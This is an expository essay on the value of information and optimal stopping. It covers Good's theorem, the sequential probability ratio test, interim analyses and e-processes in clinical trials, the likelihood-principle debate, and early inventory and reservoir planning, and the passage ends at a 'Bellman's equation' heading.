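I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the expected value of one more observation, before subtracting its cost, is never negative. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Ayer was criticising a theory on which a probability only relates a statement to some evidence. On that theory, a horse's chance of winning given its jockey and its chance given everything known about the race are both correct. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's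 answer, which takes only a few lines.

Let p(s) be the agent's prior probability for state s, p(e|s) the probability of result e in that state, and u(a, s) the payoff from act a. The best expected payoff without looking at the evidence is

max over a of [ Σₑ Σₛ p(s) p(e|s) u(a, s) ].

If the agent looks first, it is

Σₑ max over a of [ Σₛ p(s) p(e|s) u(a, s) ].

In the upper expression the agent must use the same act for every result, whereas in the lower one it chooses the best act for each result, so the lower total cannot be smaller. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probabilities after result e are proportional to p(s) p(e|s), so the agent then prefers the act that maximises the inner sum. The two expressions are equal only if some single act is best, or tied for best, whatever the result.

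The proof needs several assumptions:

- The evidence is free, in time and attention as well as money.
- The agent will update by Bayes' rule and then maximise expected utility.
- Looking does not change the available acts or their payoffs. A house buyer may do worse by commissioning a survey if the seller hears of it and raises the price.
- The expectation uses the agent's own probabilities. If the engineer's test is really only 40 per cent accurate, following it raises the chance of a mistake from 50 to 60 per cent, although the engineer expects it to help.

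The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson recognized the importance of the last assumption in 1931. Torsell shows that she gave two arguments about a series of bets. One assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events, and concludes that a better-informed bettor actually wins at least as much. The other drops that assumption and concludes only that the better-informed bettor's expected winnings are at least as large. Frank Ramsey had proved a result like Good's in a note that stayed unpublished in his lifetime, and Leonard Savage proved one independently in 1954.

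### Why looking one step ahead misleads

Good's theorem is that free evidence is never harmful, but the engineer has to pay for each test. Stopping when the next test costs more than it is worth gives the wrong answer after the first result.

Suppose the first test points to the left valve. The engineer is now 80 per cent sure that the left valve is faulty, so stopping has an expected cost of 20. If the engineer may take only one more test, that test has no value, because neither result would give a reason to change the choice. If it points left again, the engineer replaces the left valve. If it points right, the odds are even and the left valve is still as good a choice as the right. Taking the test and then deciding has an expected cost of 24, compared with 20 for stopping now.

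But when further tests are available, continuing has an expected total cost of only 13.65. The second test is worth buying because the results may split, and another test would then be worth 30 again. Even committing in advance to two more tests would be worthwhile. Together they cost 8 and reduce the expected loss by 9.6, from 20 to 10.4, although the first of them is worth nothing by itself.

An engineer who looks only one step ahead stops after one test at any price above zero. When a test costs 4, the total cost is 24 instead of 17.65. When a test costs 1, the total is 21, while waiting for a lead of three would cost about 6.4. Looking one step ahead can make the engineer stop too early, but never too late. If the next test is worth its price even when sampling must then end, the engineer is right to buy it, because stopping afterwards remains an option. If it is not, the calculation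 does not show whether to buy the test.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that a similar problem can arise with the quality of a single test. Under certain conditions, the marginal value of information starts at zero. Suppose a forecaster must name a number between 0 and 1, the truth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the penalty is 100 times the square of the error. With no evidence, the best answer is 0.5 and the penalty is 25. A test with accuracy 0.5 + d moves the best answer to 0.5 + d or 0.5 − d and reduces the expected penalty by 100d². A test that is right 51 per cent of the time is therefore worth 0.01, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth 1, a hundred times as much for ten times the improvement. If the price of accuracy is 20d, a test is worth buying only if its accuracy exceeds 70 per cent. Someone who finds that a little information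 does not repay its cost is therefore mistaken to conclude that more would not either.

The result requires that a small amount of information, whatever it shows, shifts the agent's belief only slightly, and that the best act also shifts only slightly or stays the same. The engineer's problem at the start violates the condition on acts. The odds are even, so the slightest evidence decides which valve to replace, and a test with accuracy 0.5 + d is worth 100d however small d is. A small chance of decisive news violates the condition on beliefs. If the engineer is 80 per cent sure and an inspection has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the faulty valve for certain, the inspection is worth 1 per cent of 20, and a 2 per cent chance is worth twice as much. Radner and Stiglitz's warning therefore applies to weak, noisy evidence, not to every small amount of information.

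### Why the best rule has two thresholds

The lead-by-two rule stops when the engineer is confident enough that a particular valve is faulty. The best rule has this form for any two simple hypotheses when observations are independent and each costs the same. Let p be the engineer's current probability that the left valve is faulty. The expected cost is 100(1 − p) for replacing the left valve now and 100p for replacing the right one. Plotted against p, both costs are straight lines.

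The cost of continuing depends on the plan for further testing. Each plan has one expected cost if the left valve is faulty and another if the right one is. Its overall cost is the average of the two, weighted by p and 1 − p, so it is also a straight line when plotted against p. The engineer picks the lowest-cost plan at each value of p, so the cost of continuing follows the lower edge of all these lines. This edge is concave, meaning it can bend downwards but never upwards.

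If the engineer is certain, replacing the right valve costs nothing and another test costs at least 4, so the curve for continuing lies above the cost of acting at both ends of the graph. Because the curve is concave, it can cross below each of the two straight lines only once, moving inward from the end where that line is zero. The beliefs at which testing is worth its cost, if there are any, therefore form a single interval with a threshold at each end. *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003), from the same MIT course as the earlier notes, gives the full argument.

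For the valves, the thresholds are about 0.89 and 0.11. Starting from even odds, a lead of one gives a belief of 0.80 and a lead of two gives 0.94, so the engineer stops at a lead of two. An engineer who begins 70 per cent sure of the left valve should stop as soon as the left leads by one, which takes the belief to 0.90. The same engineer should replace the right valve only once it leads by three.

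These thresholds stay the same throughout the test. Past costs cannot be recovered, and future results depend only on which valve is faulty, so an engineer who is 80 per cent sure faces the same choice after one test as after 101. A limit on the number of tests changes this, and an engineer who is 80 per cent sure should stop when only one test is left.

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so fixed thresholds on belief are also fixed thresholds on the likelihood ratio. The optimal rule is therefore a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT).

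### Proving the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem

This result holds for a particular prior and particular costs. Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem, that an SPRT has the smallest expected sample sizes for its error probabilities, depends on neither. Their proof introduces a prior and costs as an intermediate step, then eliminates them.

For any SPRT whose likelihood thresholds lie on either side of 1, the proof first finds a problem in which that test has the lowest expected total cost. When the cost per observation is very high, the two belief thresholds meet, and as it falls towards zero they move apart towards 0 and 1. The ratio between the corresponding likelihood thresholds changes continuously with this cost, so some cost gives the chosen SPRT's ratio. Adjusting the prior then scales both likelihood thresholds together until they match the SPRT's.

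Now take a rival test whose error probabilities are no larger. Its expected loss from mistakes is no larger either, but its total cost cannot be lower, because the SPRT is the cheapest rule. The rival therefore cannot save on observations overall. If p is the prior probability of the first hypothesis,

p × (rival's extra observations under the first hypothesis) + (1 − p) × (rival's extra observations under the second) ≥ 0.

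This alone would still let the rival use fewer observations on average under one hypothesis and more under the other. But we are still free to choose the relative losses from the two kinds of error. If one loss is much larger than the other, the same SPRT can minimize expected total loss for a prior p as close to 0 or 1 as desired. As p approaches 1, the second term vanishes, so the rival cannot use fewer observations on average under the first hypothesis. As p approaches 0, the same holds under the second. The expected sample sizes and error probabilities don't depend on p, so the conclusion applies even to people who hold no prior. Rivals with infinite expected sample size require a separate argument.

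Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, points out a gap in the original proof. Wald and Wolfowitz needed to show that their optimal rule was certain to stop. They could not rely on the fact that an SPRT is certain to stop, because their argument that the rule was an SPRT already assumed that it was optimal. Skibinsky avoided this circularity while keeping the outline of their proof, and also removed an unstated restriction on the two distributions.

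### Deciding when to stop testing a patient

Doctors face the engineer's problem when they order tests in stages. Foo and Chang (2026) applied the same recursion to existing patient records in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*. In three of their four datasets, they counted an unnecessary intervention as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 5, so a doctor should intervene when the risk exceeds one in six. They then added an illustrative cost for the money, delay and discomfort of each further stage of tests. The table gives the average total cost if testing stops at the same stage for every patient.

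| Condition | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.116 |
| Heart disease | 0.486 | 0.444 | 0.476 |
| Diabetes | 0.446 | 0.447 | 0.478 |

For breast cancer, the last stage measures the most abnormal cells in the sample and prevents enough mistakes to justify waiting. For heart disease, it is best to stop after the exercise test. Imaging and invasive tests improve the prediction by the usual statistical measures, but they reduce the loss from wrong decisions by only 0.008 and add 0.04 in costs. Glucose, body mass index and age are enough for diabetes, but only by a small margin. The second stage reduces the loss by 0.009 and costs 0.01, so it would be worth adding if it were slightly cheaper.

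In the diabetes data, adding blood pressure, skin thickness and insulin at the third stage raises the loss from wrong decisions from 0.437 to 0.448, even excluding the cost of the tests. Foo and Chang suggest that these measurements add more noise than signal. An ideal Bayesian would give useless measurements no weight, but a statistical model has to estimate their weights from a few hundred patients and gets some of them wrong. The higher loss doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the model doesn't update as the theorem assumes.

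Foo and Chang also acknowledge that they estimate the value of continuing as if the next stage were the last. They call this conservative, but it can lead to stopping too early, and the same shortcut makes the engineer stop after one test. Their use of averages may matter more, because the table compares fixed plans for whole groups of patients, while the recursion is meant to be applied to each patient separately. Moving from the exercise test to imaging leaves the recommendation unchanged for 88 per cent of heart patients. If doctors could achieve the same reduction in loss by imaging only the 20 per cent of patients whose risk is closest to the threshold, the average cost per patient would fall from 0.04 to 0.008 and imaging would break even.

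## Does stopping early distort what the data show?

Wald's test and the engineer's rule both account for the fact that testing may stop at any point, depending on the evidence. Investigators often take the riskier approach of applying a test meant for a fixed sample repeatedly as results come in. This produces more false alarms than the test's stated rate. Stricter thresholds can correct that, but not the tendency of early stopping to exaggerate the effects that investigators find.

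### Repeated looks at an ordinary test

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with a standard one. The usual test divides the estimated difference by its standard error, which measures the typical size of the random error in the estimate. The difference counts as statistically significant if this ratio, the z-score, is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the drugs are equally good, which is the null hypothesis, that happens 5 per cent of the time. A committee that checks the results after each fifth of the patients, and stops the trial the first time the z-score passes either threshold, has five chances to find a difference by luck instead of one.

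In 1969 the medical statistician Peter Armitage, with McPherson and Rowe, calculated how much repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate. With equally spaced looks, it rises from 5 per cent for one look to 8.3 for two, 14.2 for five, 19.3 for ten and 24.8 for twenty. Five tests on separate groups of patients would raise it to 22.6 per cent. The rate for five looks is lower because each look includes all the earlier patients, so successive z-scores tend to agree. An investigator who can continue indefinitely is still certain to pass 1.96 eventually, even if the drugs are identical.

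The same thing happens in simulations of a realistic trial. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a comparison of two groups with up to 200 patients each and a look at the data after every ten patients per group. They tested only for benefit, with a target false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent. Repeating the ordinary test at all twenty looks raised the rate to 14.8 per cent. Stopping when the Bayesian probability that the drug is better passed 97.5 per cent gave 13.5 per cent, so switching to Bayesian probabilities does not by itself remove the problem.

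### Stricter boundaries

The simplest fix is a higher threshold. In 1977 Stuart Pocock calculated the constant threshold that brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5 per cent. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and then falls. The table gives both for five equally spaced looks, along with a third based on 1983 work by Gordon Lan and David DeMets.

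| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Lan–DeMets version | False-alarm allowance used so far (Lan–DeMets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 4.88 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.36 | 0.08% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.68 | 0.76% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.44% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.03 | 5% |

Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easier but requires stronger evidence at the final test. A final z-score of 2.2 falls short, although it would be significant in an ordinary test. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary leaves the final threshold almost unchanged, at 2.04 instead of 1.96, because it uses so little of the allowed false-positive risk early on. It amounts to a constant threshold on the running total of the evidence, since the z-score at each look is that total divided by the square root of the number of looks so far. To keep a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, a trial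 with five looks that uses Pocock's boundary must plan for about 21 per cent more patients than a fixed-sample trial. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, it needs only about 3 per cent more.

Both boundaries assume a fixed timetable, but committees often meet when their members are free. In Lan and DeMets's method, the investigator sets a spending plan in advance, which states how much of the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm the trial may use by the time any given fraction of the data is in. The threshold at each look is set so that the chance of a first false alarm there equals the amount added since the previous look. If the committee first meets halfway through the trial, the spending plan in the table allows 0.3 per cent, and the threshold is 2.96.

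The timing of looks may therefore vary, but it must not depend on the results. A committee that calls an extra meeting for the following week because it saw a z-score of 2.9 has violated the assumption behind the calculation.

### Evidence that stays valid whenever one stops

An e-process removes the need for a timetable. It is a running score that is never negative and whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, whatever rule the investigator uses to decide when to stop. The investigator rejects the null hypothesis if the score reaches 1/alpha, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

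Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, guarantees that stopping when the score first reaches 20 produces a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of runs. Suppose the investigator stops at 20, or at some final observation if the score never gets there. The expected score on stopping is at most 1. If more than 5 per cent of runs reached 20, those runs alone would contribute more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 to the average, and the other runs could not offset this because no score is negative. The final observation can be as late as one likes, so the limit also holds for a test with no end date. Looking less often, or giving up early for an unrelated reason, can only reduce the number of false alarms.

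*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows in general form that Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-process. In the shell test, if B is the better shell, each round multiplies the ratio by an average of 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1, so the expected ratio stays at 1 however many rounds the Navy fires. The same is true for any data. Averaging the ratio under the null hypothesis means multiplying the ratio for each result by the result's probability under that hypothesis. That probability is also the ratio's denominator, so it cancels, leaving the probabilities under the other hypothesis, which sum to 1.

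Ville's limit is exact here. The ratio first passes 20 when A leads by eight, which brings it to 25.6, and the chance that the worse shell ever leads by eight is 1 in 25.6, or 3.9 per cent. Wald's upper threshold for 5 per cent errors was 19, slightly less than 20, because his test also has a lower threshold, which ends some runs that would otherwise have ended in a false alarm.

A drug trial needs a further step, because the null hypothesis is that the two response rates are equal, whatever their value. Sokolova and Sokolov describe a solution based on betting. The investigator starts with 1 unit of money and takes patients in pairs, one from each group. Before each pair, the investigator stakes a fraction of the money on the new drug. The investigator wins the stake if only the patient on the new drug responds and loses it if only the other patient responds. If both respond or neither does,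 no money changes hands. When the drugs are equally good, winning and losing are equally likely whatever the shared response rate, so the expected amount of money stays at 1, which makes the amount of money an e-process.

The size of the stake affects how many pairs the test needs, but the limit on false positives holds at any stake. If the investigator expects response rates of 45 and 30 per cent, a win has probability 0.315 and a loss 0.165. The money then grows fastest with a stake of 31 per cent of the current total, which is the difference between the two probabilities divided by their sum. At that stake, the logarithm of the money rises by an average of 0.024 per pair, so the money takes about 155 pairs to reach 40, the threshold for a 2.5 per cent test.

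Online surveys suit this method because responses arrive continuously and researchers can stop collecting them at any time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) applies it to surveys in which people choose between profiles, such as political candidates, whose features vary at random. The chance of stopping before reaching the fixed sample size was often above 50 per cent, and the surveys often needed, on average, over a quarter fewer respondents.

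But their scores are only approximately valid, because they rest on estimated quantities instead of a fully known distribution. *Asymptotic e-processes* (Massiani, Schulze and Mollenhauer, 2026) explains that approximation is riskier here than in an ordinary test because small errors compound when a score is built by multiplication. If the average factor under the null hypothesis is 1.001 instead of 1, the guaranteed limit on false alarms in a 5 per cent test rises to 5.5 per cent after 100 observations and 13.6 per cent after 1,000. Massiani and colleagues therefore guarantee such scores only up to a time horizon, which lengthens as the approximation improves.

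### What the freedom to stop costs

Using an e-process lowers a trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Sokolova and Sokolov measured this loss in their simulated trial, where the true response rates were 45 and 30 per cent.

| Rule, with twenty looks | False alarms | Power | Average patients per group when the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, repeated | 14.8% | 93.3% | 74 |
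| O'Brien–Fleming type | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| E-process | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 |
| Bayesian, threshold raised to about 99.8% | 2.0% | 68.8% | 134 |

The e-process missed 28 per cent of real effects, twice as many as the planned boundary, and needed almost as many patients. With only five looks the gap was wider, with power of 68.6 per cent for the e-process and 87.0 per cent for the planned boundary. Part of the reason is that the e-process used less than half of its allowance of false alarms (first column). Its threshold also limits false alarms at looks between the scheduled ones and after the 200th patient, and those looks never took place.

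How much power the e-process loses depends heavily on the size of the effect. When the drug raised the response rate from 10 to 30 per cent, the e-process with five looks had 97.8 per cent power and the planned boundary 99.9. When the drug raised the rate from 30 to 40 per cent, the e-process had 26 per cent power and the planned boundary 55. A badly chosen stake lowers power even more. In the main simulation, staking 10 per cent of the money instead of 31 cut the power to 12 per cent.

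Sokolova and Sokolov also simulated a trial with the death rates from the RECOVERY trial of dexamethasone for Covid-19, which were 22.9 per cent with the drug and 25.7 per cent without. With 2,000 patients per group, the e-process detected the difference 31 per cent of the time. A single ordinary test at the end would have detected it about 54 per cent of the time.

An investigator who knows roughly when the looks will happen should therefore use a planned boundary. An e-process is the better choice when nobody can say in advance how many looks there will be or whether the study will be extended. It also helps in very small trials, because the usual boundaries rely on a normal approximation that can be poor after only 20 patients, whereas the betting score is exact at any sample size.

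### Why early stopping exaggerates the effect

All these methods control how often a useless drug looks effective, but they do not make the estimate of a drug's benefit accurate when the trial stops. In one of Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trials, the true benefit was 15 percentage points, but the estimate after ten patients per group was 40. It was 36 when the e-process crossed its threshold, at 50 patients per group, and 33 when the trial crossed the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, at 60. By the 200th patient it had fallen to 24.

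Selection causes the distortion. A trial stops early for benefit only if its estimate is high at that moment, and high estimates are partly due to luck. Suppose a drug's true benefit is 10 points and the standard error halfway through the trial is 5 points. With two looks, O'Brien and Fleming's first threshold is 2.80 standard errors, so the trial stops if the halfway estimate is at least 14 points. About 21 per cent of trials stop there, and their average estimate is 16.8 points. The other trials were, on average, unlucky in the first half, so their final estimates average 9.1 points. With a stricter threshold, fewer trials would stop early, but their estimates would be more exaggerated because only larger ones would pass.

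Dirk Bassler and colleagues looked for this pattern in published medical trials in a 2010 study known as STOPIT-2. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials of the same 63 questions. They measured the relative risk, the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in stopped trials was 0.71 times that in completed ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If completed trials showed a 20 per cent reduction in risk, stopped trials would typically show about 43 per cent. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together did not show a significant benefit.

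The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Selection would produce this pattern, since luck plays a larger part in small samples. Trials with a formal stopping rule did no better than trials without one, which is unsurprising because such rules control false alarms, not the size of the estimate.

Statisticians including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes objected to the comparison. It groups trials by whether they stopped early, which depends on their results, so it would find a gap even if the treatment worked equally well in every trial. In the two-look example, the true benefit is always 10 points, yet stopped trials average 16.8 and completed ones 9.1. Completed trials are therefore a biased standard, and the gap between the two groups overstates the error in the stopped ones.

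In the example, the simple average of the estimates across all trials is 10.7 points, slightly above the true effect of 10. Weighting each trial by its number of patients gives exactly 10, by Wald's identity, which holds whatever the stopping rule. A reviewer who pools stopped and completed trials this way gets roughly the right answer, while one who excludes the stopped trials as unreliable gets 9.1 and underestimates the drug's effect.

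The objection is a sound criticism of the 0.71, but it doesn't help a doctor who has read only one trial, which stopped early. The pooled average works because completed trials balance the stopped ones, but a dramatic early result may discourage anyone from running another trial. The doctor would be right to expect a smaller benefit than the trial reported.

Investigators can limit the problem by stopping when the estimate is precise enough, whether or not it differs from zero, as Molitor and colleagues describe. A lucky high estimate then does not by itself end the study. Molitor and colleagues also use confidence sequences, which are ranges with, for example, a 95 per cent chance of containing the true effect at every look simultaneously. These are wider than ordinary confidence intervals and remain valid after early stopping, although the estimate inside them may still be too high.

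Another remedy is to combine the estimate with prior knowledge. Suppose similar drugs have benefits of around 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5. A Bayesian doctor who reads of a 16.8-point benefit with a standard error of 5 gives the two sources equal weight and expects a benefit of 10.9 points. The doctor would make the same correction if the investigators had planned to stop at that number of patients. By this logic, the reason for stopping does not matter once the data are known, a claim statisticians have argued about since the 1950s.

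### Does the stopping rule change what the data mean?

Suppose shell A wins nine rounds and loses three, and the Navy wants to know how surprising this would be if the shells were equally good. If it planned to fire twelve rounds, the chance of nine or more wins is 7.3 per cent. If it planned to fire until A had lost three times, the chance of needing at least twelve rounds is 3.3 per cent. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the same results are significant under the second plan but not the first. Dennis Lindley and Lawrence Phillips published this example in 1976, with coin tosses instead of shells.

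According to the likelihood principle, the stopping plan doesn't matter. If A wins each round with probability p, the observed sequence has probability p⁹(1 − p)³ under either plan, so the likelihood ratio between any two values of p is also the same under both. Bayes' rule uses the data only through these ratios. When Leonard Savage heard the idea from George Barnard in 1952, he thought it scandalous and "so patently wrong", but by the end of the decade he could scarcely believe that anyone resisted an idea "so patently right".

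In their 1984 monograph *The Likelihood Principle*, James Berger and Robert Wolpert made the fullest case that the plan for stopping an experiment should not affect the conclusions drawn from its data. They argued that if the plan did matter, an analyst would need to know what the investigators would have done had the results been different or the money run out. Two colleagues who ran the experiment together with different plans in mind would then have to draw different conclusions from the same data.

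Allan Birnbaum made a more formal argument in a theorem published in 1962. He started from two principles that many opponents of Bayesian methods also accept. The first is that if a coin toss decides which of two instruments to use, the analyst should judge the measurement by the accuracy of the instrument actually used. The second is that features of the data that carry no information about the unknown quantity should not affect the conclusion. Birnbaum argued that anyone who accepts both principles must also accept the likelihood principle.

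Armitage put the opposing case to Savage at a seminar in London in 1959. He agreed that likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule, but saw this as a defect. An investigator can keep sampling until the z-score passes 1.96, which is certain to happen eventually. A Bayesian who began by treating all possible effects as equally likely would then be at least 95 per cent sure that the effect lies in a range that excludes zero, even if the true effect is zero. Armitage argued that when an investigator stops because the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, anyone who does not know this will be misled.

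The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed this into a general account of evidence. On her view, data support a claim only if the method had a good chance of exposing the claim if it was false. Sampling until the z-score passes 1.96 has no such chance, so reaching that threshold is no evidence of an effect. The stopping rule matters because it determines what the method could have detected, whatever the investigator privately hoped. In 2014 she also disputed Birnbaum's theorem, arguing that his proof applies its two principles in incompatible ways.

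Bayesians have a good reply to Armitage's example, because the example depends on treating all effects as equally likely from the start. Someone who thinks the null hypothesis might be true can give it its own probability and compare it with a spread of possible effects. The Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio averaged over that spread. Suppose the possible effects follow a normal distribution around zero with the same standard deviation as a single observation. A z-score of 1.96 after 10 observations then favours an effect by 1.7 to 1. After 100 observations the same z-score favours the null hypothesis by 1.5 to 1, and after 1,000 by 4.6 to 1. So if an investigator has to sample for a long time to reach 1.96, the data favour the null hypothesis.

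E-processes narrow the disagreement further. When the null hypothesis specifies the exact distribution of the data, a Bayes factor against it is an e-process. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, by Ville's inequality, whatever the stopping rule. In such cases a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule and still satisfy someone who cares only about error rates. This does not hold for most clinical trials, because their null hypothesis does not specify the shared response rate. Sokolova and Sokolov note that most Bayes factors in that setting are not valid e-values, and their simulation shows how far the error rate of a fixed Bayesian threshold can exceed the intended level.

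Sokolova and Sokolov's reanalysis of a surgical trial from 1965 shows where the two views still differ. Seven of the 100 patients who had operation A died, compared with one of 100 for each of operations B and C. The original Bayesian analysis gave a 98 per cent probability that A was more dangerous than B, and the same for A and C. The order in which patients entered the trial has not survived, so the reanalysis used a randomly generated one. The betting score against equal death rates then peaked at 15.3 for A and B, below the threshold of 40, and at 45.8 for A and C.

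The two comparisons have identical totals, and both scores finish at about 12.5. The peaks differ because the single death on B came after five deaths on A, and the single death on C came after all seven. Under the e-process rule, an investigator would have stopped and declared a difference in the second comparison but not in the first. Anyone who accepts the likelihood principle would say that the final evidence is equally strong in both. The rule still limits how often investigators declare a false difference, but that guarantee describes the procedure, not what these 200 patients show.

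The right view to use depends on who is deciding. The engineer with two valves has a prior, bears the costs and chooses the tests, so only the current probability matters. A drug regulator judges evidence from companies that gain from stopping at a favourable point, and it may not share their priors. The regulator therefore has good reason to accept some loss of statistical power in exchange for a limit on false approvals that holds whatever the company believes.

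### What drug regulators accept

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials that allows for both views. As Sokolova and Sokolov describe it, the draft gives companies three options. They can use simulation to set a Bayesian threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent, as most Bayesian trials submitted to the FDA have done so far. They can agree a prior with the agency and base the decision directly on the resulting probability, without that calibration. Or they can weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, much as Wald assigned a loss to each kind of mistake.

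Medical journals have sometimes been less flexible. Editors at *JAMA* asked for conventional statistics in the report of a Bayesian trial of a heart device. Berry supplied them, but he now adds a note to such figures saying they are "descriptive and have no inferential content".

In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, endorsed the draft guideline E20, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), for public consultation. It covers trials whose design may change in planned ways after an interim analysis. According to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, the draft calls for appropriate estimates of the treatment effect as well as control of false alarms, so it addresses both distortions.

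Drug companies broadly welcomed the draft. But Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that they objected to having to justify an adaptive design, which they said would take more effort than justifying a conventional one. E20 was still a draft after the June 2026 ICH meeting, where the only guideline adopted in final form was an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*.

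## How did the idea pass from statistics into planning?

The manager of a spare-parts store faces a choice much like the Navy's in the shell test. Each week the manager sees how much stock is left and either orders more or waits. In the summer of 1950 the US Office of Naval Research set a small group to work on this problem at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation serving the US Air Force. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, had worked with Blackwell and colleagues on their general treatment of Wald's problem two summers earlier.

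### The Navy's stocks

*Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization* (Klein, 2007) cites an estimate that the Navy kept records on more than three million kinds of item. Many businesses and some military units controlled their stocks with two bins. When staff emptied one bin, they ordered more and drew on the other. The economists Arrow and Jacob Marschak wanted to know how large the bins should be when demand is uncertain, and the mathematician Theodore Harris helped them.

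In *Optimal Inventory Policy*, Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951) described a rule for ordering stock that uses two numbers, s and S. If the stock at the start of a week is at or below s, the storekeeper orders enough to bring it up to S, and otherwise orders nothing. The best values of s and S balance the cost of storage, a fixed charge for each order and a penalty for running out.

They worked out the average cost when demand follows an exponential distribution, in which small demands are common and large ones rare. Suppose demand averages one unit a week, where a unit might be a hundred parts, and orders arrive at once. Storing a unit for a week costs 1, placing an order costs 8 and running out costs 100. Minimising their formula gives

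S − s = √(2 × 8/1) = 4 and s = log(100/(1 + 4)) = 3.

When the stock falls to 3, the storekeeper should order enough to bring it back up to 7. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones, each using its best order level.

| Rule | Average cost per week |
|---|---|
| Top up to 4.6 every week | 13.6 |
| Wait until the stock runs out, then order 13.7 | 14.7 |
| Order up to 7 when the stock falls to 3 | 8.0 |

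The gap between the two numbers comes from the fixed charge. If ordering were free, the storekeeper would top up every week. Quadrupling the charge doubles the gap.

Earlier writers on stock control had started from an acceptable chance of running out, much as users of Wald's test start from alpha. Arrow and colleagues instead derived that chance from the costs. Their simplest model covers a single period. If demand is roughly normal with a standard deviation of one unit, a penalty ten times the cost of buying and storing one more unit justifies a 5 per cent chance of running out, and a penalty a hundred times that cost justifies a 0.3 per cent chance.

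With many periods, today's order also affects later costs. The engineer with two valves could work backwards from the last permitted test, but a store has no last week. Arrow and colleagues used the fact that every week poses the same problem. If L(y) is the expected cost of all present and future weeks, starting with stock y, then

L(y) = this week's expected cost + α × expected value of L(next week's stock),

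where α is slightly below 1 and discounts later costs. They solved this equation for a given S and s, and then looked for the pair with the lowest cost. They did not show that the best rule has this two-number form. According to Klein, Herbert Scarf proved that in 1960 for storage and shortage costs proportional to the quantities involved, and for some more general costs.

### Massé's reservoirs

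The French engineer Pierre Massé had reached a similar method ten years earlier without knowing of Wald's work. He was running hydroelectric plants in the Pyrenees when war broke out in 1939 and coal became scarce. Releasing water through the turbines saved coal immediately but left less water to save coal later. Massé sketched his solution in 1940 and published it in full in 1944, in *Application des probabilités en chaîne à l'hydrologie statistique*. Arrow and colleagues learned of his work only after they had finished their own paper and added a note regretting this.

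Massé's rule is to release more water as long as the extra water saves more coal now than it could be expected to save later. At the best release, the two savings are equal. *Water Value Computation* (Aam and Gjelsvik, 2018) explains that the value of stored water can be stated in grams of coal per kilowatt-hour, so engineers could compare the two savings directly even when coal had no market price.

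The hardest decision came at the end of summer. About three autumns in four were wet, and a full reservoir would then overflow. Assuming water kept in September is wasted in a wet autumn, keeping it is worthwhile only if it would save more than four times as much in a dry autumn as it would if used immediately.

A two-month example shows the calculation. A reservoir holds 2 units of water and will receive no more. Demand is 2 units this month and is equally likely to be 1 or 3 next month. Coal meets any demand that water does not. Each month, the first unit of coal costs 1, the second 3 and the third 6, because the cheapest plants run first.

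| Water saved | Coal cost this month | Expected coal cost next month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

If the engineer saves nothing, for example, next month's coal costs 1 when demand is low and 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 when it is high, an average of 5.5. Saving one unit is best.

Massé's rule gives the same answer without the totals. Saving one unit means burning coal now at a cost of 1. Next month that unit will replace coal costing either 1 or 6, an average of 3.5, so it is worth keeping. Saving a second unit would mean burning coal now at a cost of 3. Next month that unit would replace coal costing 3 if demand is high and nothing if demand is low, an average of 1.5, so the engineer should release it.

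If next month's demand were certain to be 2, the two units would be worth 3 and 1 instead of 3.5 and 1.5. Uncertainty makes stored water more valuable because the coal it replaces in a bad month is so expensive.

### Bellman's equation

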